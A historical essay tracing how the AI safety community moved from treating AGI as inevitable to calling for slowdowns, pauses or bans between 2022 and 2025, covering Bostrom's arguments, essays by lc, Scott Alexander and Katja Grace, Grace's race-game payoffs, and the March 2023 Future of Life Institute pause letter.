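# The AI safety community's turn from assuming AGI was inevitable to advocating restraint, 2022–2025

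## What the AI safety community assumed before 2022

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, writers and activists who work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed humans on essentially all of them. Until about 2022, most people in the community assumed that somebody would build AGI and that their task was to make it safe. Between 2022 and 2025, a growing share of them began to call openly for AGI development to be slowed, stopped or banned.

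Inevitabilism, the older attitude, is the assumption that AGI will arrive whatever anyone does, so people can influence only how it arrives. Restraint advocacy means openly asking companies or governments to slow, pause, stop or ban some AI development.

Many members came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and effort do the most good. Others were rationalists, a circle of writers and programmers interested in clear reasoning. The rationalists argued on a website called LessWrong and the effective altruists on the EA Forum, though many people wrote on both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed one of the community's research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, from 2005 until it closed in April 2024, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. His book *Superintelligence* became a best-seller in 2014,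 according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Another institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, worked on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

### Ties to the companies

Some of the people who feared AGI were also trying to build it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the London company DeepMind, told LessWrong in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, TIME reports. That year he also called AI the "number 1 risk for this century", according to NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*. Google agreed to set up a safety and ethics review board as part of its 2014 purchase of DeepMind.

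The AI safety community had financial and personal ties to OpenAI, a leading AI laboratory. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) discloses that the OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Seven months later Open Philanthropy recommended an eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, for MIRI, which worked only on the dangers of AI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017).

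The Amodeis then left OpenAI to found Anthropic. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) reports that at least nine colleagues joined them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety work, led the first funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also invested. According to Anthropic, the next round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent effective altruist.

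Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the community, found it odd that safety researchers and AI developers were so close. In an August 2022 essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), he asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, explains that the two groups wanted the same future, a technological utopia with AGI as the best tool for reaching it, and disagreed mainly about how hard alignment would be.

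That is one writer's diagnosis, but it fits the community's early texts. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined existential disaster broadly enough to include a failure to develop technological civilization. People who thought this way might want to delay AGI, but they could hardly want to give it up permanently.

### Three claims inside one assumption

Inevitabilism usually combined three claims: AGI will arrive whatever anyone does (inevitability), the AI safety community cannot stop it (powerlessness), and trying to stop it would make things worse (backfire). Any of these can be true while the others are false, and they have different implications for what to do.

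Bostrom made the best-known argument for inevitability. In a 2002 paper, he wrote that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is "probably impossible to prevent". He argued that in a world with many independent powers and little surveillance, someone will violate any ban, and that with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. He wrote that superintelligence brought "dangers that we will have to face at some point no matter what".

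Bostrom limited his argument to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time and usually those trained with the most computing power, do need large plants, because their chips come from a handful of very expensive factories. Bostrom could not have known this in 2002, but it weakens his argument when applied to frontier models, which later advocates of restraint wanted to limit.

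A few years later, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more general version in *The Future of Humanity*. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will sooner or later obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that neglecting a line of research only delays the result, because general progress in instruments and understanding eventually makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

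He called it a conjecture and named two ways it could fail. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried, or it might be within reach and still never be developed. He also left open that funding decisions could change which capabilities come sooner, and that people might never use a capability they obtain. Most importantly for the later quarrel, the conjecture includes no dates, so delaying AGI for a century would not contradict it.

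The EA Forum's reference entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, keeps the condition that development must continue but drops the words "important basic", so the conjecture covers every capability the laws of physics allow.

Another argument for inevitability is based on competition. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer or country to go faster because others may get there first. If a technology promises a decisive advantage, whoever declines to build it loses to whoever does, and one side's goodwill doesn't change that. This argument is more relevant to timing than Bostrom's is. It also depends on politics, since a treaty that all sides could verify would remove the pressure.

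The powerlessness claim is more modest. Governments or a large public movement might be able to stop AGI even if some researchers and donors could not, since, as the researcher Katja Grace heard people say, they could barely convince AI professors that the risk was real. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a community in which people had "dismissed and ignored" strategies for actively slowing AI, although not speeding it up was a popular idea. Someone who accepts only the powerlessness claim has a reason to put scarce talent into technical research, where a few good people can matter, and also a reason to seek more powerful allies.

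The backfire claim was that campaigning for restraint could do harm. A campaign might slow the careful companies and leave the reckless ones alone. It might offend friends inside the laboratories whose goodwill safety researchers needed. Halting the training of large models might produce a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates during the halt and allows a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes. A demand outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without being dismissed, might make others stop listening to the community on smaller matters. Anyone who believed this had reason to be discreet and to stay on friendly terms with the companies.

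The claim that a campaign would backfire by slowing the careful companies is hard to reconcile with a strong belief that AGI is inevitable, because anyone who makes it accepts that campaigns can slow companies.

### The strategies that followed

The most direct response to the belief that AGI was inevitable was to solve alignment first. If nobody could control when AGI arrived, a method for making it safe had to be ready by then. MIRI worked on this reasoning for years. Much of the plan's appeal was that it required no cooperation from governments or rivals. But it could succeed only if alignment could be solved in the time available and whoever built AGI used the solution.

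A second plan tried to address that last difficulty by putting careful people in the lead. Sam Altman, then president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, explained the reasoning in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015. A later lawsuit made the email public, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

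Even if humanity will develop AI at some point, it does not follow that Google is about to, or that adding a competitor will improve matters. Altman's argument also required that the character of the winner determine the outcome, and that the benefit of a better winner at least outweigh the harm of speeding up the race by entering it.

Seven months later, OpenAI's founders wrote publicly that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a "leading research institution" that put a good outcome for all above its own interest (OpenAI, 2015). In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further, saying that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

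Open Philanthropy reasoned in much the same way about its grant to OpenAI. It expected leading laboratories to be essential for technical safety research, for the respectability of the subject and for later policy debates. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Anthropic's founders also chose to build the kind of AI they worried about. In its launch statement, Anthropic (2021) promised computationally intensive research on large systems that would be "steerable, interpretable, and robust". There is a serious technical argument for this approach. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

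But the plan depends on the leaders being careful and staying careful, and OpenAI's founders did not even trust one another to do that. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and that the structure Musk was asking for could make him a dictator. OpenAI's wording also became less careful. The copy of the founding announcement that Brockman and Sutskever (2015) published as *OpenAI Announced* called for AI to be distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's website now has the sentence without "safely", and Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company has also removed the word from its mission statement.

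In 2002, Bostrom recommended differential technological development. Because bans are not fully effective, he argued, people should influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. Vaccines should come before biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines themselves. At the time, he wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people manage nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Applied to AI, the same principle would suggest a different conclusion, pushing safety research ahead of raw capability.

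### Restraint before 2022

Some people had nonetheless considered stopping. Holding back dangerous technology is half of Bostrom's principle, and the same 2002 paper contains a much harsher proposal. Bostrom imagined that one laboratory had a machine able to assemble almost anything atom by atom, and that others would soon have one too, before any defence existed. He argued that states should then temporarily limit its use, with thorough monitoring, put pressure on countries that refused, and as a last resort use force against them, even pre-emptively. His example was nanotechnology, but the same reasoning could also apply to other technologies.

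OpenAI's founders also considered constraints, but they put starting the laboratory first. In June 2015 Altman proposed delaying a letter on regulation until the new project was under way, as Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows. That November he planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI has published. Outside the companies, the neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel called in June 2021 for a "Butlerian Jihad" against AI, a term from the novel *Dune* for a revolt against thinking machines.

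By August 2022, Alexander wrote, many people in AI safety already believed that the best chance was to delay superintelligence until someone knew how to align it. Grace warned that she had seen a large community through a "one-person window". She granted that people had discussed coordinating to slow AI at some later stage, but she found no plan to slow it now that was described that way. Habit, more than a settled belief that restraint was wrong, may explain why the community did not pursue it before 2022.

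### What restraint can mean

Grace uses "slowing down" for everything from a fall in funding to a permanent end to some systems. The proposals after 2022 differ too much for one word to cover them:

- A slowdown lets development continue at a lower speed, for instance because money moves elsewhere or because each new model has to pass more tests.
- A pause is a halt in some AI development for a limited time or until a stated condition holds.
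- A conditional pause is a promise made in advance to stop if a system shows a stated danger or if safeguards are missing.
- A shutdown is an indefinite worldwide halt to frontier AI development.
- A prohibition is a legal ban on building a defined kind of system, with or without conditions for lifting it.

These cannot be neatly ranked by strictness. A prohibition on superintelligence could leave every existing chatbot company in business, while a shutdown would end the training of new frontier models. Some commitments only look like restraint. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, typically one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The other project would still be trying to build AGI, now with OpenAI's help.

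The cases of the turn, in rough order of date, are these:

- 2022: writers in and around the community argue in a series of essays that slowing AI is thinkable.
- March 2023: an open letter asks for a six-month pause.
- March 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls for a shutdown.
- From 2023: protest and campaign groups form.
- September 2023: contributors to the EA Forum debate whether a pause would help.
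- From September 2023: AI companies promise to pause under stated conditions.
- January 2024: MIRI announces its move from alignment research to seeking a halt.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- October 2025: a public statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.
- Throughout: donors decide whether to pay for any of it.

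## The 2022 essays that argued slowing AI was thinkable

Three essays from 2022 challenged the habit of leaving restraint out of discussions about AI safety. The LessWrong writer lc published the first in April, Scott Alexander the second in August, and Katja Grace the third and longest in December. Only lc wanted a campaign to slow AI. Alexander mostly opposed one, and Grace asked readers to think about slowing AI before dismissing the idea.

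### Persuading researchers to stop

On 2 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky posted an announcement on LessWrong, "Death with Dignity", that treated the failure of alignment as close to certain. Three days later, in *What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like*, lc (2022) argued from similar pessimism that the less hope people have for alignment, the harder they should work to delay AI.

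lc's model was Israel's policy towards the Iranian nuclear programme. Israel builds missile defences but doesn't rely on them. It also gets its allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to persuade Iranian scientists to defect. According to lc, no Israeli strategist would call all this pointless on the grounds that Iran will get the bomb eventually. "Eventually" might mean never, or after everyone now alive has died, and each day without the bomb is worth having anyway. Many LessWrong readers thought AGI more dangerous than an Iranian bomb. By their own beliefs they should have been trying to get the leading researchers to stop, yet lc found the idea "quasi-taboo".

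lc was proposing conversation, though the comparison sounds alarming. As a trial, lc had joined the chat server of EleutherAI, a non-profit that released large language models for anyone to use, and argued politely with several members for about an hour. Many of them already accepted the case for worrying about AGI. Some admitted the group should not have published a blog post about one of its techniques, and soon afterwards EleutherAI took steps towards using its models for alignment research. lc suspected the conversation had helped but had "no idea" whether it did in the long term. The essay ends with a plea for somebody to found an organisation that would do such outreach properly, test what works and help researchers who quit find other careers.

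Commenters pointed out that an hour with people who already half agreed is weak evidence about DeepMind. The top commenter warned that a researcher who has met one hostile activist will be harder for the next, politer one to reach. Another objected to the analogy with Iran because Iran has a limited number of nuclear engineers and centrifuges, while any AI researcher who quits is easy to replace. lc replied that only a few laboratories were producing the ideas that moved the field forward, but conceded that delay would fail once computing power was the only bottleneck. By contrast, later advocates of restraint mostly regard computing power as the easiest thing to control.

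In the comments, one reader who had long argued against calling for bans, believing it was better to convince the industry than to antagonise it, explained a change of mind. One of the two reasons was that AGI now seemed likely around 2030 rather than 2040, which left less time to win the industry over. Another commenter saw how many readers agreed with lc and wondered whether the consensus against such campaigns had ever been real. lc's essay has 678 points on LessWrong, about twice as many as Yudkowsky's announcement. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, from the same month, makes a similar complaint, that MIRI could have kept working on alignment while telling everyone else to try something different.

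### Alexander's reasons for keeping the peace

In "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", Alexander took up lc's question of why people who feared AI companies did not oppose them. His main answer was that opposition would hurt the wrong companies. He thought only DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic could be shamed into slowing down, and if they did, Facebook or Salesforce would take the lead. He asked readers whether they would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

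He admitted that he had invented the dates. He added that if the real choice were between 2030 and 2060, thirty more years of alignment research might persuade even the sceptics. A lot depends on the size of the gap, and he gave no evidence that it was closer to four years than to thirty.

Alexander was friendlier to measures that would slow everyone at once. He suggested that worried researchers might ally with trade unions, civil libertarians and conservatives who distrust technology. The largest companies might even welcome a rule that let only three of them research AGI, provided they did it slowly. Privacy law could restrict training data. American rules wouldn't bind China, though, and he thought an agreement with it would be very hard to reach. When he said so to specialists in AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

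Another reason not to oppose the AI companies was the benefit of staying on good terms with them. The companies paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. By campaigning against AI research, the AI safety community could lose all this, along with the goodwill of the students and academics it hoped to recruit. Friendly companies might also agree to stopgaps, and Demis Hassabis had sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down near superintelligence. Alexander called the case for "betraying" the companies "pretty slim". But Hassabis had not promised to slow down, and people who depend on a company's favours are in a weak position to press for a promise.

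AI Impacts replied that the community lacked an equivalent of the environmentalists who campaign for other sources of energy. Such people would want long life, abundant energy or space travel, but would refuse to accept that AGI is inevitable and would ask whether to pursue those goals directly. Grace similarly suggested that more applications of existing AI could do a lot for medicine.

### Technologies that people held back

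Grace's essay appeared on 22 December. peterhartree's EA Forum post sharing it, *Katja Grace* (2022), quotes her tweet that people had "like eighteen reasons to dismiss this idea out of hand". She took three of the reasons from Alexander and the rest from conversations. Alexander's three were that the careful side would lose a race, that worldwide coordination was too hard, and that asking for a slowdown meant "defecting" against friends at AI companies.

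Grace's strongest complaint was about a double standard. For years people had taken on the huge technical difficulties of alignment with enthusiasm, but they gave up at once when the difficulty was political. She granted that slowing AI would be hard, but it was far from obvious to her that it would be harder than designing a safe machine capable of taking over the world before anyone else built a dangerous one.

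She challenged the belief that valuable technologies always arrive by listing about ten that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. Some of these cases are much better guides to AI than others.

One of Grace's examples is a vaccine against strep A bacteria. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. So a single regulator can hold back something of great value for decades. But the agency already had the power to forbid trials, and in 2022 no comparable body could forbid the training of an AI model. The death toll also measures the need for a vaccine, not how much buyers could have paid for one. And the case is an awkward one to cite in favor of caution, since the delay may have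 caused many deaths, and Grace herself spoke of "probably-excessive caution".

The genetic modification of humans is a better test of race dynamics. Grace pointed out that countries with very different cultures barely pursue it, without any explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of embryos that became babies. This is good evidence that rival countries can show restraint, but weaker evidence about AI, because an edited child takes twenty years to grow up and a new model can earn money in weeks. The ban also failed once. The world can survive that with gene editing, but Bostrom had earlier worried about technologies where a single violation would be fatal.

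Nuclear technology is the most troubling case. Many countries sharply slowed the building of power stations, while the nuclear powers accumulated thousands of warheads. Grace called non-proliferation an impressive piece of coordination, and it did keep the number of nuclear states small. But a commenter on LessWrong argued that if AI followed the same course, the world would lose many of the benefits and still get the military systems.

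She also used penicillin to argue that economic forces are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of the mould in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. The example is evidence against the idea that somebody always seizes a valuable opportunity, but it is less relevant to AI, because several rich companies were already pursuing it by 2022.

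The examples show that a valuable technology can be held back, but not that this is possible when large companies are already selling it and rival governments want it.

### Is it a race?

Grace thought people spoke of an AI arms race without checking what each side stood to gain. To make the point, she set out three small games in which two players each decide whether to build. Building always lowers the builder's payoff by 1 unit.

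In the ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other player has, which is worth 10. In the suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anyone builds. In the safety-or-suicide race, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses 10 if anyone builds, and if the players survive, the arms-race rules apply.

| Game | Neither builds | Both build | Only one builds |
|--|--|--|--|
| Arms race | 0 each | −1 each | +9 for the builder, −10 for the other |
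| Suicide race | 0 each | −11 each | −11 for the builder, −10 for the other |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 each | −6 each | −1 for the builder, −10 for the other |

In the bottom row, a lone builder loses 1 and then has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, for an average of −1. The other player loses 10 whether the disaster happens or the rival wins. If both players build, each loses 1 and then has an even chance of losing 10, for an average of −6.

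In the arms race, a player should build no matter what the other does, because building yields 9 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if the other builds. In the suicide race, it is always better not to build, so a rival's existence is no reason to hurry. In the safety-or-suicide race, the best move is to copy the other player. Holding back yields 0 instead of −1 if the other holds back, and building yields −6 instead of −10 if the other builds.

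Grace's payoffs imply thresholds at which one kind of game turns into another, though she didn't calculate them. If p is the chance of doom, a lone builder expects 9 − 20p, which is better than the 0 from not building only if p is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, building yields −1 − 10p, which is better than the −10 from not building only if p is below 90%. So below 45% each player should build whatever the other does, from 45% to 90% each should copy the other, and above 90% neither should build.

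The numbers are illustrative. Grace said that she had made them up and that extinction is not really ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If the payoff for extinction is −100 for each player and the payoff for losing to a rival is still −10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because a player whose rival builds faces the same risk of death either way. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than losing should therefore refuse to build first even at fairly low risks.

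In the middle range, a little suspicion is enough to start a race that neither side wants. With Grace's original numbers and a 50% chance of doom, a player should build if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to build. Grace drew the related conclusion that holding back makes little sense against an opponent who is mistaken and racing anyway, but can be a good strategy when combined with communication. Below a 45% chance of doom, talking isn't enough. At 40%, two players who build each expect −5, while two who hold back each get 0. But each would gain by breaking a promise to hold back, so they'd need an enforceable agreement.

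The players also act on the risk they believe in. In the survey Grace cited, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%. On her original numbers, people who believe that are in an arms race, even if their estimate is wrong. Much of the disagreement over racing is therefore about how likely doom is, which better game theory won't settle.

Grace's friends had an argument that was harder to answer. If the rival would do worse things with the future, even a small chance of surviving a rushed AGI might justify racing to put a slightly better winner in charge. Grace answered with a spreadsheet in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival spends nothing on safety, an unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival is somewhat more likely to spoil the future. The best choice in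 her model is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, even though these assumptions seem to favor racing. This is because the rival can use half of the safety work, and losing to a rival with a partly safe AGI is better than winning with an unsafe one.

The result depends heavily on that half, because giving up the race would gain nothing if the rival ignored the research. Grace said that the models probably weren't very good, and claimed only that the right speed was much less obvious than people assumed.

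### Coordination without a treaty

The second difficulty Alexander raised was coordinating the whole world. Grace thought people were picturing one enormous treaty that every party would be tempted to break, when most coordination is more ordinary. Everyone avoids eating sand because nobody gains by eating it. People don't wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them beautiful, because it would look strange. If AI is bad for whoever builds it, spreading good information might produce much of the coordination needed. Countries could also pass similar rules separately, since any government has reason to fear losing power to machines.

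One LessWrong reader found the weak point in comparing AI development to eating sand. Most steps in AI development turn out well and can make developers rich, unlike the first few spoonfuls of sand. Each new model is only slightly better than the last, and nobody knows which one will be fatal. If 99 laboratories decide to stop and one disagrees, that one can still go ahead.

The plan also depends on people believing in the danger. Grace thought convincing them was easier than her friends supposed, though her evidence was mostly anecdotal. She couldn't remember ever having trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, and some of them, including a makeup artist and a driver in Santiago, were already worried about advanced AI. She guessed, admittedly with little evidence, that persuading the ten most relevant lab leaders would produce a decent slowdown. A commenter replied that most AI companies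 wouldn't spend even a small part of their profits on safety, so they were unlikely to give up those profits, and that stronger evidence of danger had to come first. That seems right about the companies in 2022, but it isn't a reason not to try persuading everyone else.

Grace thought even a short delay would be valuable. A one-year delay would give safety researchers another year to work, and politics and public opinion can change quickly, as they did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. She wasn't worried that regulators might not understand AI, because officials often slow down industries they don't understand without meaning to. But rules that slow everything could also slow safety research, which would make a delay much less useful.

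### The charge of "defecting"

Many people in the AI safety community feared the social consequences of trying to slow AI more than the practical difficulty. Grace quoted the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because voters and politicians like research that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected it to backfire by making AI researchers see the safety side as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Her historical examples are a fairly good answer to his first point, since governments restrict medical research even though it cures diseases.

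Yudkowsky had also worried that spreading fear of AI would alienate the top laboratories. In a note, Grace quoted his argument from earlier in 2022 that if the leading developers held back, others would be able to destroy the world within about two years. He thought the leaders' restraint would only delay this unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. In March 2023 he called for something close to such a halt.

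Grace argued that asking AI researchers to be careful is cooperative and shouldn't be called "defecting", because they don't want to destroy the world and many of them take the risk seriously. She added that they have no moral right to endanger everyone else. She thought that if one side builds dangerous machines while the other keeps quiet for fear of giving offence, the arrangement reflects who has power and shouldn't be called cooperation. She accepted that the companies might retaliate, but said people should describe that as a practical worry, "we might get punished", and stop treating caution as a betrayal.

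She was right about the language, but Alexander's practical worry still applies, because changing what people call the cause doesn't restore a safety team's access to the newest models. How much that loss matters depends on what the team was achieving with the access, which neither of them tried to measure.

Grace also questioned who "we" referred to. People who said that "we" would lose to China or damage "our" friendships usually meant the United States or the AI safety community. But many people outside the community had a stake in the matter and no such friendships to lose. If only fear of China kept the United States from passing laws, she argued, then China was well placed to propose that both countries slow down. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and the hundred or so who replied seemed much like their American colleagues. Their replies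 are a reason not to treat Asia as unreachable, though they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would accept.

### Objections to the December essay

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, disagreed both with the aim of slowing AI and with making it a priority. His first objection was that slowing AI would create overhangs in algorithms as well as computing power, making it easier for a later misaligned system to take over. His second, a more concrete version of Alexander's fear, was that public pressure might lead to limits on companies that say they are building AGI, which tend to have safety teams, but miss companies that build the same thing and call it a tool. He also had limited time and thought he could do more good by getting developers to use sound alignment techniques.

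The second objection is about how to draft the law, because limits based on the computing power used in training would apply to both kinds of company. The overhang objection is harder to dismiss, and it became a central dispute in the September 2023 debate over a pause.

Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed with many of Grace's points but thought her title didn't fit them. In a comment under peterhartree's post, he wrote that she had grouped together very different things, including cutting investment in computing power, moving people into safety work, restraint in releasing products and raising the alarm, and that many of these were already happening. He would have reserved the phrase "slowing down AI" for reducing the rate at which the world's AI capabilities improve, whether or not companies release the systems. He agreed that few people were working on that.

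Another reader asked Brundage whether releasing fewer products would also slow capabilities by cutting off funding. He thought the link was weak, because video games and other businesses had paid for much of the progress in chips, and DeepMind was valuable to Google mainly for systems that weren't at the cutting edge. He added more than once that this might change.

He identifies a weakness in the essay. Grace's list of ways to slow AI ranges from choosing not to work on it to restricting the production and trade of chips. The mild measures make restraint look ordinary, but most of the objections concern the severe ones. In the 1940s, physicists arranged for journals to delay publishing nuclear research to keep it from Germany, but that is very weak evidence that governments can ration chips.

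Grace claimed less than her admirers and critics sometimes supposed. Her first guess about whether to try to slow some AI research was a strong "probably", and by the end of the essay she "could go either way" on particular measures in the near term, but tentatively said yes. She didn't think humanity would avoid AGI forever, and she allowed that great efforts might delay it by only a couple of years. She also left open several arguments for going faster, including that safety research works better on more advanced systems. She mainly asked people to stop ruling out the whole subject in advance.

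The essay did well by that standard. It has 556 points on LessWrong, where a reviewer later called it probably very influential, because around the time it appeared slowing AI became a much more common goal among people the reviewer knew. But the reviewer was uneasy that campaigners were finding allies through worries about jobs, copyright and disinformation, and thought those arguments would also count against a great many harmless technologies. In a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace took questions about an open letter that asked laboratories to pause.

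## The March 2023 open letter for a six-month pause

Three months after Grace's essay appeared, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The institute, a think tank founded in 2014, had close ties to the AI safety community. Its co-founders included Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind. Its president was the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The institute had earlier published the Asilomar AI Principles, which called for planning and managing advanced AI with care that matched the stakes. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) also mentions the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons.

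### The demand

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the institute encouraged research to make those models safer and more accurate. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the main developers. If they couldn't arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

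The letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help governments create AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research.

The institute took one of its better arguments from OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased computing power. The institute wrote that it agreed and that the point was "now".

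The proposal lacked many practical details. The institute didn't say how to measure a model's power. It later suggested using the total computation in a training run and pausing only runs above a threshold, which it didn't specify. It also never explained how anyone would verify the pause. Tracking large pools of computing power would be the obvious way, but governments were supposed to set up that tracking during the pause itself.

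The length was ambiguous too, because "at least 6 months" set no maximum. The institute also wrote in the letter that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. People who read this as the condition for resuming could sign in the hope of a halt lasting decades, as could people who wanted only a short pause.

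### Signatures, real and false

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories did not help draft it.

The letter is dated 22 March, but the press began covering it a week later. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 on 5 May 2023, and its page for the letter showed 31,810 in August 2026, so about seven in eight of the signatures arrived within the first six weeks.

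Some early signatures were fake. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready, and the form accepted names without checking them. Pranksters added people who hadn't signed, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute tightened its process and then vouched for the names at the top of the list, but not for the thousands further down, so the total is a poor measure of support.

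The prominent signatories included Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, and Erik Hoel, who in 2021 had called for a revolt against thinking machines. Three DeepMind researchers signed, as did the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. But most signatories had no training runs of their own to pause, and the institute's selection of prominent signatories from May 2023 includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

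Elon Musk's signature brought the letter both publicity and suspicion. His foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, and on 9 March he had incorporated a new AI company, X.AI. Critics could easily portray the letter as his attempt to slow down competitors who were ahead of him.

### Why six months?

The institute believed that the leading companies would like to pause but kept racing because they feared their rivals wouldn't stop. It thought a public commitment from all of them would remove that fear. It didn't expect other countries to catch up during the pause, because six months was too short and only the few largest training runs would stop. It admitted that the regulatory work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped a pause would help create the political will for it.

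The institute cited as a precedent the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre after which it later named its AI principles. Biologists had halted experiments on combining genes from different organisms. At the conference they prohibited some experiments and designed safety rules for others, and the field then made great progress. Asilomar is a good example of a pause that helped a science, but the biologists were halting their own experiments, while most of the 2023 signatories were asking other people to stop.

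Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, made a different case in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He expected the pause itself to slow progress very little, because companies could go on collecting data and refining their existing models, and when they finally trained GPT-5, it would be almost six months better. He valued the pause as practice in cooperating. He thought at most four laboratories could train anything beyond GPT-4 in the next six months. If they made a small sacrifice together, they would have some reason to trust one another with a larger one later.

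He also thought training was the right step to restrict. A large training run is slow and expensive and needs specialised equipment, whereas small groups can easily build on a finished model.

Mowshowitz gave the six months a clearer purpose than the institute did, but his argument depended on the companies agreeing, and he thought a pause was unlikely. If they refused, they would learn that they couldn't trust one another.

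### Doubts among people who feared AI

Several people in the community thought the institute had asked for too little. Yudkowsky refused to sign for that reason, as he explained in TIME. Soares had the same complaint but signed because he saw the letter as a step in the right direction. Leahy didn't agree with all of it but called it a good reality check. When Mowshowitz surveyed the reactions, Grace was leaning towards signing and had drafted a point-by-point reply to the critic Matthew Barnett.

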